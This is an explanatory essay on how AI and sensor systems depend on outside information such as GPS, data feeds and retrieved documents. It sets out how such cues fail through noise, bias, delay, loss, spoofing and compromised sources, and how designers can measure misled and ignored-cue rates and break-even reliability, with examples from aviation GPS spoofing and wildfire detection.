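# AI systems that depend on off-board information, and their robustness to unreliable or false cues

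## What outside information does for an AI system and how it can fail

Many AI systems act on information they did not gather themselves. A car's navigation computer gets its position from satellite signals, a ship's collision-warning software plots the positions that other ships broadcast, and a chatbot answers a question about a new law from a web page that a search engine found. Their results are only as good as these sources, which the systems do not control and often cannot inspect.

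An *outside source*, or off-board source, is anything beyond the system's own sensors and model that gives it information, such as a signal, a data feed, a database, a person or another model. A *cue* is a piece of outside information that directs the system's attention, estimate or answer. *Local capability* is what the system can do with its own sensors, memory and model when no cue arrives. On an airliner, for example, satellite positioning is an outside source. The inertial navigation system provides local capability because it calculates position from the aircraft's own movement and, as ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* explains, does not depend on satellite signals.

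The boundary between local capability and outside information is sometimes unclear. A road map stored in a car's memory still works when the radio link drops, so it counts as local capability. But someone else surveyed it, so it contains their mistakes and omits roads built since.

### Where the words come from

The terms "on-board" and "off-board" come from military sensing, where they distinguish what an aircraft carries from what reaches it by radio from elsewhere. Lockheed Martin (2000) used the two terms together when it announced a trial for the Joint Strike Fighter, the aircraft that became the F-35. In simulated attacks, a test-bed aircraft worked with a separate radar surveillance plane to locate fixed and moving targets. Lockheed Martin's later *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification* keeps the distinction, listing five sensor systems on the aircraft separately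 from the "off-board tracks and measurements" that arrive over two data links. A track is a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading.

Cueing grew out of a shortage of sensors. *Multiple-sensor cueing using a heuristic search* (1991) describes a surveillance system with a limited number of adjustable sensors, each able to cover only a small part of the surroundings, so something has to decide where they point. One solution is for the sensors to direct each other. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) describes how this works in the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network in which ships and aircraft share their radar measurements. If a sensor could pick up a target but has not yet done so, the network cues it to concentrate on the target's known location instead of searching broadly. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-55* (2012),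 a field manual on collecting information, likewise advises staffs to combine sensors that cue one another, so that each makes up for the limits of the rest. An Army Research Laboratory report describes software that applies rules to incoming sensor data and recommends or starts the follow-up action, which an operator otherwise has to start by hand.

For AI systems in general the word has to cover more than pointing. A number can be a cue, and so can a sentence.

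### Three jobs a cue can do

A cue can show a system where to look, as it does with fire lookout cameras. In the camera networks that Climate Central describes, software continuously sorts images into smoke and no smoke, the system zooms in to check, and a human analyst reviews the pictures before an alert goes to the fire agencies. California's network alone has more than 1,200 cameras. Satellites can also detect these fires. The *Wildland Fire Data Portal* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, offers a tool called the Next Generation Fire System, which searches satellite data for signs of heat. NOAA (2026) expects it to become fully operational later in 2026. According to *Next Generation Fire System (NGFS) Heat Detections*, a help page from the wildfire-alert service Watch Duty, the system can detect a fire as little as one minute after the fire's energy reaches the satellite, and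 it has found fires as small as a quarter of an acre. However, the detections appear on the map as large polygons because the satellites have low resolution.

Suppose such a hotspot turned a lookout camera towards a ridge. The satellite would narrow the search from the whole horizon to one sector, and the camera would determine whether there was smoke. A false hotspot would waste some of the camera's time and leave another sector unwatched for a while, but it would not by itself raise an alarm.

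A cue can also supply a quantity that the system uses directly in a calculation, as when a satellite receiver's coordinates and time are used to calculate a route. *Multimodal Wildland Fire Smoke Detection* (Baldota, Ramaprasad and colleagues, 2022) describes SmokeyNet, a neural network that processes weather-sensor measurements together with camera images. The network combines the weather data with the pixels rather than using them to aim the camera, so a faulty weather sensor could change the result even when the image is clear.

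A cue can also supply an answer. An airline's chatbot may tell a passenger whether a ticket is refundable by finding a policy page and repeating it, and a general-purpose model may pass an X-ray to a specialised model and adopt its diagnosis. In both cases, most of the reasoning happens outside the system that gives the answer. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks pointed out that this can make conclusions harder to check. If AI on a sensor sorts the data and passes on only the unusual items, the original image may no longer exist when a person further along wants to see it. Danks was writing about military surveillance and argued the point without measuring it, but it applies wherever one program passes its conclusions to another without the evidence.

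The job a source does depends on how it is used, and one source can do all three. A hotspot gives a lookout camera a direction to point, fire-spread forecasting software a starting coordinate, and a resident checking the map an answer about whether the hill is burning. If the hotspot is false, the camera loses a few seconds, the forecast starts in the wrong valley, and the resident may leave home unnecessarily.

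### Why designers accept the dependence

The most obvious reason to use outside information is that it extends a system's range. Bath and colleagues describe access to every track for every participant as one of the main gains of the naval network, including tracks of objects that a participant's own sensors cannot detect. Outside information helps just as much when obstacles block the view. A car at a blind corner cannot detect a cyclist behind a parked lorry, however good its cameras, but a car coming the other way may have the cyclist in full view and can report the position by radio. Measurements from several angles also reduce the error in an estimated position, and tracks break off less often because one sensor can cover the gaps of another.

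Language models need outside information for a different reason. Their training stops at some date, so they can only get later information, such as a timetable that changed this morning, from outside.

Outside information can also save money. Bath and colleagues point out that a ship with old radar can use the most modern sensors in its group without an upgrade. Civilian designers reason the same way when they fit a cheap satellite receiver instead of precise inertial instruments, or run a small model that looks facts up instead of a large one that has learned them. Outside information therefore tends to replace local capability as well as add to it, and it is easy to miss at the design stage that the system would need the omitted instruments if the cue failed.

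### How outside information fails

An invented example shows how the main failures appear to the system receiving the information. A ferry approaches its dock at 500 metres a minute. Once a minute, a radar station on shore sends the ferry's docking computer the remaining distance in metres.

| What the ferry receives | Minute 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
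| Correct readings | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Random noise | 3,040 | 2,470 | 2,020 | 1,450 | 1,020 |
| Constant bias of 1,000 m | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Delay of two minutes | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Loss after minute 1 | 3,000 | 2,500 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Spoofing from minute 2 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Compromised station from minute 2 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
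| A second station with the same bias | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

Random noise scatters readings around the truth, which shows up as jitter. Averaging helps, and the five errors in the noisy row happen to add up to zero. But the receiver cannot tell how large the noise is from a single message. For example, CIMSS's *Wildfire Notification* (2026), from a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the centre of a possible Californian fire to six decimal places of a degree. The last decimal place represents about eleven centimetres on the ground, far finer than a satellite that draws large polygons can resolve.

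A constant bias shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The readings look smooth, but a ferry's docking computer could still show a kilometre to go when the ferry hits the dock. Some errors of this kind recur whenever the same conditions do. CIMSS discusses a satellite fire detection from June 2024 that coincided with a solar farm and involved no tampering. The analysis identified the cause from the signal's spectrum and the location of the panels, information that the alert did not contain.

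Delay means that a correct reading arrives late. The more general problem is *stale information*, which was correct when recorded but has since become wrong, such as a map that still shows a closed road as open. In the table, delay and bias produce the same numbers as long as the ferry holds its speed. When it slows down, the delayed readings catch up while the biased ones stay a kilometre out. A time stamp would distinguish the two immediately, provided the sender's clock is right. The U.S. Army manual has staffs attach to each request the latest time at which the information would still be useful, which is sensible given its example of imagery requests that take 72 to 96 hours to fulfil.

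Loss means that nothing usable arrives, because equipment breaks, a tunnel blocks the signal, or somebody blocks it on purpose (*jamming*). Loss is easy to notice when a source sends regular readings, because the readings stop, but harder to notice when a source reports only events. If a fire satellite stops transmitting, the map shows no new fires, just as it would on a day without any. When the GOES-East weather satellite went into safe mode on 15 June 2026 and stopped transmitting, CIMSS put a notice saying so at the top of its wildfire page, above a fire record three weeks old. Without that notice, a visitor could have assumed there were no new fires.

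*Spoofing* is sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology told ERR News that jamming "essentially means shouting over the real signal", whereas spoofing gives the device a false location. Satellite positioning is open to both because the signals come from about 20,000 kilometres up and are weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammed aircraft loses its satellite position and its instruments can show the loss, but a spoofed aircraft still has a position and may follow it off course. In the ferry's case, the spoofed distances shrink by 400 metres a minute, as if the ferry had slowed a little, so the ferry has a reason to doubt them only if it also measures its own speed.

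A *compromised source* is a genuine, correctly identified source that sends false information because an attacker controls it. The spoofed and compromised rows are identical on purpose, but the two failures need different remedies. A digital signature can expose an impostor who sends false distances, because he lacks the station's key. If an intruder has taken over the station itself, the signature is valid even though the distance is wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that checks a reputable website's address won't detect that someone has broken in and edited a page.

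Lastly, several sources can share one error. If a second shore station works from the same faulty survey as the first, the two will agree to the metre, and the ferry's computer, which treats them as independent, will assign more confidence to a wrong distance. Ten fire apps that display the same satellite's hotspot provide only one observation. Shared pictures carry this risk by design. The naval network that Bath and colleagues describe prevents confusion by giving every ship a nearly identical picture. It follows that an error in the shared picture reaches every ship.

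*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) explains why engineers underrate the danger of deliberately false information. Much of the confidence in networked systems rests on the assumption that errors are accidental and largely independent of each other, and such errors do tend to average out. An opponent can instead keep each falsehood small enough to be plausible where it arrives, push several in the same direction and time them for when a decision is close. A system that learns from experience may also learn from the false evidence and drift further. The hardest opponent to defend against is an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and chooses false information that will pass it. A good record in bad weather is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against an opponent. Imani and Lan did not test their argument experimentally, so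 it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

An AI system can usually detect that it has lost an outside source of information, and it can then slow down, stop or ask for help. It often can't detect that a cue is false, so it continues at full speed.

### The trade

Designers of such a system have to decide how much it should rely on a cue. Greater reliance helps more when the cue is right and does more harm when it is wrong. For example, a ferry that docks using only the shore station's reading can sail in thick fog, but a false reading will then send it into the pier. If the ferry ignores the station, it avoids that risk but has to stay tied up on foggy days. Most designs fall somewhere between these extremes. The best balance depends on how often the cue is right, how well the system performs without it, and how bad each kind of mistake is. Designers can estimate these quantities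 and put them into a formula.

Someone building such a system, or judging whether it is fit for use, first finds out which sources it depends on and how strongly. They then decide how a cue may point a sensor, how much weight it gets and which checks it must pass, including when it comes from another vehicle, a retrieved document or another model. Next they consider the *fallback*, the mode the system enters when it has lost a source or no longer treats it as reliable, and the people who might catch what the system missed. Finally, they test the whole system.

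## Finding and measuring what the system depends on

The work starts with an inventory of the outside information the system uses. For each input, an engineer records who produces it, what path it takes to the system, how old it may be on arrival, which functions use it, and which other inputs share its origin. Most of this is in the design documents, but they seldom show shared origins, because each document covers one component. To find those, the engineer has to trace the inputs' paths back towards their sources and see where they meet.

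The list of functions needs the same care. The documents may list a position feed only as a navigation input, even though a programmer on another team has also used it to set a clock.

### One signal in sixteen systems

Airliners show how far a dependence can spread before anyone notices. In September 2023, crews flying over northern Iraq began reporting that their position was uncertain, that the inertial system had apparently failed and that the cockpit clock was wrong. Some needed a controller's directions to navigate. A false signal imitating GPS, the American satellite positioning system, caused all these faults. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, attributes almost all of the spoofing to military units that were trying to mislead drones and other weapons, and that affected airliners only because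 they were within range.

The workgroup counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use GPS in some way. One is the clock, which constantly resets itself to the time in the satellite signal. The text-message link between pilots and controllers takes its time stamps from this clock, and one type of ground station rejects messages that seem too old or appear to come from the future. A false satellite signal can therefore block messages between pilots and controllers, even when those messages have nothing to do with the aircraft's position.

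Terrain warnings depend on GPS in a less obvious way. The basic version of the warning system measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which bounces a radio signal off the surface and is not affected by spoofing. The enhanced version looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. If GPS drops out, it can use a horizontal position from the inertial system, but it still relies on GPS for altitude, and a corrupted altitude can set off false warnings later in the flight. Some weather radars get their GPS data from the terrain-warning computer instead of from the receiver, so a list of only the equipment wired directly to the receiver would omit them.

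An aircraft's backups for GPS can also depend on it. A traditional inertial system works without GPS in flight, but since about 2010 manufacturers have also fitted hybrid systems that use GPS to correct their drift, and a false position can mislead these. Ground beacons are another backup. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* describes them as independent of satellites. Their radio signals are, but the flight management computer, which works out the aircraft's position and route, uses its current position estimate to choose which beacons to tune to. OPSGROUP explains that when the estimate is false, the computer can reject a genuine beacon for being too far away.

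The table is a simplified inventory for an airliner with a hybrid inertial system, based mainly on OPSGROUP's descriptions.

| Input | Producer and path | How old it may be | Functions that use it | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | GPS satellites, through the aircraft's receiver | Current, but stored orbit data may be hours old | Navigation, terrain and runway warnings, position broadcasts | See the rows below |
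| Time | GPS satellites, through the receiver and the clock | Current | Text messages to and from controllers | GPS |
| Inertial position | Motion sensors on board, corrected by GPS | Drifts from the last correction | Navigation, backup for terrain warnings | GPS, through the corrections |
| Distance to a beacon | Ground station, by radio | Current, but the list of stations dates from its last update | Navigation | GPS, through the choice of station |
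| Positions of other aircraft | Their own GPS receivers, by radio | Current | Traffic display | GPS, and often the same false signal |
| Height above ground | Radio altimeter on board | Current | Basic terrain warnings | None |

Separate devices can still get their information from the same source. An aircraft's emergency beacon has its own GPS receiver, but in several cases in 2024 such beacons transmitted a spoofed location. The satellites that pick up distress calls can also calculate the sender's position from the time and frequency at which the signal reaches them, without using the coordinates in the message, and this method still gave the true position.

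Entries in the age column can also be misleading. A GPS receiver stores data on each satellite's orbit and replaces it when it expires. If a spoofer sends false orbit data dated several hours ahead, the receiver may keep it after the aircraft has left the area and combine it with genuine signals when the real satellites rise above the horizon. OPSGROUP presents this scenario as plausible. It cites an August 2024 flight from Delhi to Newark that encountered spoofing early on and whose recorded track then jumped about for the rest of the journey, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

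Pilots did not have this inventory when they needed it. Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer neither switches off the receiver nor protects the terrain warnings, but many pilots believed it did both. The inventory was still growing more than two years after the first reports. In January 2026, the international pilots' federation warned of effects on systems "not previously recognised as GNSS-dependent" (IFALPA, *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation*, 2026). In March, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a heavily revised guide to interference (NBAA, 2026). The functions it names include automatic beacon tuning, the text link and the artificial view of the terrain on cockpit displays (AVweb, *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*).

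An inventory therefore requires experiments as well as reading documents. On a simulator or test rig, engineers remove a source at its origin, note every function that changes, and then repeat the test with a false value. They need both tests because a receiver with no signal mostly stops supplying data, while one that accepts a false signal passes false data to everything connected to it. OPSGROUP treats the two as separate cases and lists many more effects for the false signal for this reason.

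An inventory also has to be kept up to date, because alternatives to a reliable source tend to disappear. According to The Irish Times' *‘You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems.’* (2025), GPS worked so well that ground beacons have gradually disappeared, especially where they are hard to maintain. Finnair ran into this problem in Tartu, Estonia, in 2024, when it suspended flights there for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

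### How often the signal fails

The inventory shows what a failure would affect, but not how often failures happen. For satellite navigation, published figures on frequency vary widely because people count different things.

OPSGROUP's figures come from researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and a related company, SkAI Data Services, who ran detection algorithms on the positions that aircraft broadcast. They estimated about 300 spoofed flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. OPSGROUP warns that the method misses some spoofing, so the true number could be higher. OPSGROUP's report calls the rise a 500% increase, but going from 300 to 1,500 is a 400% increase. In late 2026, Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* still gave the 500% figure, attributing it to the UN's disarmament research institute.

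In April 2026, SkAI's founder, Benoit Figuet, told CNN's Katie Hunt that GPS interference was affecting around 900 flights a day (*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1,500 for 2024, which covered only spoofing, at its summer peak. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data that put the total for 2024 at more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents, with between 700 and 1,350 flights affected per day.

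Regional counts of affected flights can exceed worldwide ones. Volokita (2025), in *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming*, cites a joint report by Sweden, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which found that interference affected 122,600 flights over northern Europe in the first four months of 2025. That is over 1,000 a day, more than Figuet's worldwide figure for a year later. The six states probably used a broader definition of an affected flight. A sharp fall in interference is unlikely to explain the difference, because EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, was still warning in July 2026 that incidents were becoming more severe and sophisticated.

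Official registers give much smaller numbers. LASI.LV's *Šogad dubultojies GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* reports 1,228 registered cases in Latvian airspace in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 26 in all of 2022. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports in 2025. Each 2025 total is about the same as a single day's total in the six-state count. A register like Finland's counts only the interference that somebody reports, and crews that encounter it on every trip may stop reporting it.

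A share of flights is more useful than a total for judging a system. The six states reported that 27.4% of the region's flights were affected in April 2025, and more than 42% in some areas. The problem is much rarer over the ocean. A presentation by Isavia ANS, Iceland's air navigation provider, describes a Canadian count based on poor accuracy values and wrong time stamps in aircraft's automatic position reports. It flagged 803 flights in Canada's oceanic airspace in the first half of 2025, or 0.4% of traffic. The methods differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly seventyfold gap. An airline that used a worldwide average to plan a Helsinki route would badly underestimate its exposure.

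Counts of the aircraft affected by a single GPS disruption can differ widely. On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea, eastern England and the Netherlands lost GPS during a twenty-minute period. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) gives a figure of around 50, from SkAI's tracking site GPSwise. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) uses a reconstruction by the data analyst John Wiseman. LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* gives the aviation intelligence group Hexbird's figure of 140. Dutch air traffic control counted seven, all approaching Schiphol. NATS, its British counterpart, received no reports from pilots, although about 40 of Hexbird's 140 aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace.

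Much of the gap comes from the difference between tracking data and reports. The seven aircraft were flying approaches that needed satellite guidance, so their crews had to report the problem. Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026) describes one KLM crew who reported that both of their GPS systems had failed. Wiseman's data also showed affected aircraft at higher altitudes, and the Dutch controllers said they had not known of every aircraft with GPS problems en route. A crew at cruising height with a working inertial system had less reason to call. Similarly, if operators of other systems learn of a bad feed only through complaints, they will hear about the cases in which a user was stuck and miss those in which the system coped, or was wrong without anyone noticing.

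A chatbot that searched for the event might find the figure of 140 in both LBC's report and Dagens PS's *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön*, and treat the second as confirmation of the first, although both took it from Hexbird. Dagens PS also names Wiseman as Hexbird's founder, so the figures of 80 and 140 appear to come from one analyst, perhaps at different stages of his work. The coverage gives better evidence of what happened than of who did it. Dutch controllers named jamming as the probable cause, and a convoy of Russian cargo ships with a naval escort was nearby, but Hexbird said it could not tell from its data whether the convoy was the source.

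Any such count should also separate jamming from spoofing. One air traffic control centre gave OPSGROUP its records for January to July 2024. It classified 595 of the 2,021 interference reports (29%) as spoofing. The proportion changes over time. In Defense News' *Researchers home in on origins of Russia’s Baltic GPS jamming* (2025), the Polish navigation researcher Jaroslaw Cydejko says that interference in the Baltic shifted in 2025 from mainly blocking signals to falsifying them.

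### Warnings that pilots learn to ignore

Aviation bodies worry more about the false terrain warnings than about the navigation errors. An enhanced warning system with a corrupted altitude can give a pull-up warning while the aircraft is at a safe height. According to a presentation published by ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, the task force behind EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) judged spoofing that triggers these false alerts to be the most severe threat in the cockpit.

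A crew that obeys a false terrain warning climbs without notice, possibly towards traffic above. The centre that supplied its records to OPSGROUP logged 36 terrain warnings caused by spoofing and eight climbs not coordinated with controllers. Crews that have learned to ignore the warnings may also ignore a real one. Ron Hay, president of the pilots' federation, told Hunt that colleagues regularly get false warnings and that "It's becoming normalized". Another pilot said that crews sometimes switch off the terrain alarm. According to the FAA guide, as quoted by Hunt, trust in such systems is hard to regain once lost. OPSGROUP's participants feared that the false alerts would undo decades of work to stop pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground.

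This testimony doesn't measure how often pilots have disregarded a genuine warning. In OPSGROUP's survey, about 70% of 1,997 respondents rated their concern as very high or extreme, but people who are worried about spoofing are more likely to answer a survey about it. Hay also said that passengers need not worry about their safety, Figuet calls the risk manageable, and Latvia's aviation authority says that interference does not endanger flights because aircraft carry several independent systems. Still, it is plausible that false warnings lead pilots to disregard genuine ones, just as people who work in a building with a faulty fire alarm learn to ignore it. If so, a false cue can do harm even after it has stopped, by making pilots less likely to respond properly to later correct ones.

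### Running the same cases four times

A system can make two basic errors with a cue. It can follow a false one or ignore a true one. To measure both, testers use cases with known answers and run each case with no cue, a correct cue, a wrong cue, and a mixture of correct and wrong cues. They keep everything else the same, so a change in the result is due to the cue.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used this design on language models. Its 920 cases come from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each case pairs a question with two real web documents that take opposite sides, and experts determined the right answer from scientific evidence. The models answered each question with no document, with the correct document, with the wrong one, and with both. When the models got both documents, the study tested each order, because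 a model's answer can depend on which document comes first.

The no-cue condition has to remove every trace of the cue. An inertial system that lost GPS a minute ago still benefits from its last correction, and its errors grow from then on, so a test that stops after a minute will overstate local capability. The wrong cues should be ones the system could meet in use. Telling a ferry that its dock is on another continent tests very little, because a ferry that rejects that message may still accept an error of 200 metres. Where the output is a number, testers also have to decide in advance how large an error still counts as right, and then try cues that are wrong by several different amounts.

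The mixed condition can expose faults that the other conditions miss. For example, an aircraft may navigate well by a genuine beacon when GPS is absent, but its flight management computer may reject the same beacon when it also receives a false satellite position.

The instructions matter as well. Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer from the document when there was one and from their own knowledge otherwise. They acknowledge that this difference could have influenced the results. A model that repeated a wrong document's claim was, in a sense, following its instructions. Before testing a real system, testers should decide whether it is meant to defer to its source, and they should test it with the instructions it will have in service.

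### Misled rate and ignored-cue rate

The *misled rate* is the share of the cases a system gets right without a cue that it gets wrong when given a wrong cue. The *ignored-cue rate* is the share of the cases it gets wrong without a cue that it still gets wrong when given a correct cue. Zhang and colleagues call these two quantities "vulnerability to misleading context" and "over-reliance on parametric knowledge", where parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training. Their best open medical model scored 31.9% on the first and 38.3% on the second.

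Neither rate means much without the other. A system that ignores every cue has a misled rate of 0% and an ignored-cue rate of 100%, and one that copies every cue has the reverse.

Suppose that testers run 1,000 cases, and that the system gets 800 right alone, 950 right with a correct cue and 400 right with a wrong one. (These numbers are illustrative.) Following each case through the three conditions gives this breakdown:

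| Result with no cue | Correct cue: right | Correct cue: wrong | Wrong cue: right | Wrong cue: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (800 cases) | 795 | 5 | 380 | 420 |
| Wrong (200 cases) | 155 | 45 | 20 | 180 |
| All 1,000 cases | 950 | 50 | 400 | 600 |

Of the 800 cases that the system got right without a cue, 420 turned wrong under a wrong cue, so the misled rate is 52.5%. Of the 200 that it got wrong without a cue, 45 stayed wrong under a correct cue, so the ignored-cue rate is 22.5%. Unexpectedly, five cases turned wrong after a correct cue, and 20 turned right after a wrong one.

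Testers have to keep the result for every case in every condition, because they can't calculate these rates from the totals alone. If a system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right without a cue and 400 right with a wrong cue, the misled rate could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. It is 50% if none of the 200 cases that were wrong without a cue became right, and 75% if all of them did.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the cue. Many AI systems give slightly different answers when run twice on the same input, so it helps to run the no-cue condition twice and count how many cases change anyway. Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results. It ignores the cases that stayed the same and compares the number that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If the cue had no effect, the two numbers should be similar. Here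 they are 420 and 20, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Detecting subtler effects takes more cases, as will testing the whole system.

### Break-even reliability

These measurements also show how good a source has to be. *Break-even reliability* is how often a cue must be right for using it to beat ignoring it. Call the system's accuracy *a* when it works alone, *c* with a correct cue and *w* with a wrong one, and let *p* be the share of cues that are right. A system that always uses the cue will then have an average accuracy of

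*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Using the cue pays when this is greater than *a*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p*\* = (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

In the example, *p*\* = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. A source that is right 90% of the time raises the system's accuracy from 80% to 89.5%. One that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 78.5%, so the system would do better to ignore it. A source can therefore be right more often than not and still make a system less accurate. Here a correct cue adds 15 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts 40, so the source must give about eight correct cues for every three wrong ones to break even.

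Break-even reliability depends on both the system and the source. If better sensors raised the system's accuracy alone to 90%, with the other two figures unchanged, break-even reliability would rise to 91%. If poorer sensors lowered it to 60%, break-even reliability would fall to 36%. The same feed can therefore help a device with poor sensors and harm one with better sensors. If a correct cue doesn't improve a system's accuracy, no level of reliability is enough. Zhang and colleagues found this with three general-purpose models, whose accuracy fell when they were given the correct document.

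The value of *p* must be estimated from the cues that the system will receive in service. Lost cues do not lower *p*, because a system that detects the loss works without them. The share of flights with GPS interference therefore cannot be used directly in the formula. Much of that interference is jamming, which blocks the signal, and only false positions are wrong cues. Where reliability varies with conditions, as GPS reliability does between the Baltic and the Atlantic, it should be estimated separately for each.

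### When some errors cost more than others

The formula above treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A ferry that stops short of its dock loses a few minutes, and one that hits the dock may injure people. To allow for this, designers can replace accuracy with average cost. If *A*, *C* and *W* are the average costs per case alone, with a correct cue and with a wrong cue, the break-even point becomes

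*p*\* = (*W* − *A*) / (*W* − *C*)

With every error weighted as 1, this again gives 73%. The next table uses the same 1,000 cases but separates the errors the system already made on its own from those a cue introduced.

| Cost of each error | Total cost alone | With correct cues | With wrong cues | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost 1 | 200 | 50 | 600 | 73% |
| Errors introduced by a cue cost 5, others 1 | 200 | 70 | 2,280 | 94% |
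| Errors made alone cost 5, introduced ones 1 | 1,000 | 230 | 1,320 | 29% |

The second row resembles the ferry if its errors when working alone are cautious and a false distance sends it into the pier. The ferry should then ignore any source that is right less than 94% of the time. The third row is closer to a fire lookout camera that sometimes misses fires when working alone. A missed fire can do great harm, while a false hotspot mostly wastes an analyst's time. Such a system can benefit from a source that is wrong more than two times out of three. The system's accuracy is the same across the rows. People who disagree about whether a feed is reliable enough may be disagreeing about how bad each kind of error is, so it helps to write that down before looking at the results.

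### When an attacker chooses the moment

All of this assumes that wrong cues occur more or less at random across cases. Accidental faults are often close enough to random, but an attacker may choose when the cues are wrong. The source's average reliability is then a poor guide to the harm it can do.

In the worked example, a wrong cue changes a right answer to a wrong one in 420 of the 1,000 cases. In the other 580, the system either resists the cue or would have been wrong anyway. Some random wrong cues fall on those cases, so it takes about 273 per thousand to cancel the benefit of the source. An attacker who can tell which cases are vulnerable needs only 150, because each well-placed false cue removes one of the 950 right answers that correct cues would give, and the system gets 800 right without cues. Targeting alone therefore raises break-even reliability from 73% to 85%.

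An unreliable source is worse still when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the source is right 95% of the time, far above either threshold, and an attacker controls the other 50 cues in each thousand. The system makes about 50 ordinary errors, plus 50 that the attacker has chosen. Without the source, it would have made 200 ordinary errors. If each chosen error does more than three times as much harm as an ordinary one, the system is worse off for using the source. A ferry operator could easily be in this position, since an attacker would save the false distances for crowded boats approaching in fog.

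A source's good record gives little protection either, because an attacker can leave it alone through months of trials and start interfering afterwards. The aviation statistics also don't provide a value of *p* for this situation. OPSGROUP found no example of anyone aiming false signals at a particular civilian aircraft, so its counts describe aircraft affected by signals that weren't aimed at them. For a system that someone may want to mislead, designers have to ask how much harm a wrong cue would do at the worst possible moment, and use the source only for functions in which they could accept that harm.

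## Pointing a local sensor with an outside cue

Turning a lookout camera towards a reported fire is one of the safer uses of outside information, because the system checks the report against the camera's images before anyone acts on it. This protection weakens when the report is too imprecise to aim the camera, when reports arrive faster than the system can check them, or when the report also influences how the system interprets the images.

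### From hotspot to confirmed fire

Cueing pairs a sensor that covers a wide area coarsely with one that covers a small area in detail. For example, a weather satellite scans a whole region every few minutes and detects unusual heat. Software converts the hot pixel into a latitude and longitude and sends the coordinates and observation time to a lookout camera. The camera's computer calculates the direction from the camera to that location, turns the camera and zooms in. Its smoke-recognition software, or classifier, then confirms or rejects the cue. After a rejection, the camera can search the surrounding area or return to its usual scan.

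In practice a person often does some of these steps. At Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, satellite alerts go to analysts, who look for the fire with wildfire cameras or ask outside agencies (Daily Energy Insider, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company deploys Satellite Fire Detection and Alerting System*). The cue can also be a phone call. Emergency callers can get a fire's location wrong, and cameras can confirm where it is (University of Nevada, Reno, *ALERTWildfire*). Drone detection, at airports for example, can follow the same pattern. In one version, radar, radio and acoustic sensors locate a possible drone and automatically turn a camera towards it so that an operator can see what it is (US Department of Homeland Security, *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations*, 2025).

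A good cue mainly saves time. Suppose a camera needs 60 narrow views to cover the full circle and spends two seconds on each. A blind scan then takes 120 seconds, and finding a fire in a random direction takes about a minute on average. With a good cue, the camera needs only one view, which takes two seconds plus the time to turn. A two-minute scan is realistic. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Eyes on Wildfires*, the cameras in one American network complete a sweep about every two minutes, though in 12 wider frames.

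A satellite may also detect a fire before anyone calls. Slides by NOAA's Pavolonis describe a fire in Inyo County, California, that the agency's satellite system detected ten minutes before the first emergency call. In PreventionWeb's *NOAA unveils powerful convergence AI and science revolutionary next generation fire system*, Oklahoma officials credit satellites with the first detection of 19 fires in one outbreak. Pavolonis helped develop the system, and neither source gives the number of fires the system missed.

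### Whether the fire is in view

A cue saves this time only if the fire lies inside the view once the camera has turned. Call the radius of the view *R*, and let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the position error on each axis, east–west and north–south. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the true position, the chance that the fire is in view is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*R*²/2σ²)

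The formula adds up the chances of every possible miss distance from zero to *R*. It gives these results:

| Position error σ | View radius 1,000 m | View radius 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 86% | over 99% |
| 1,000 m | 39% | 86% |
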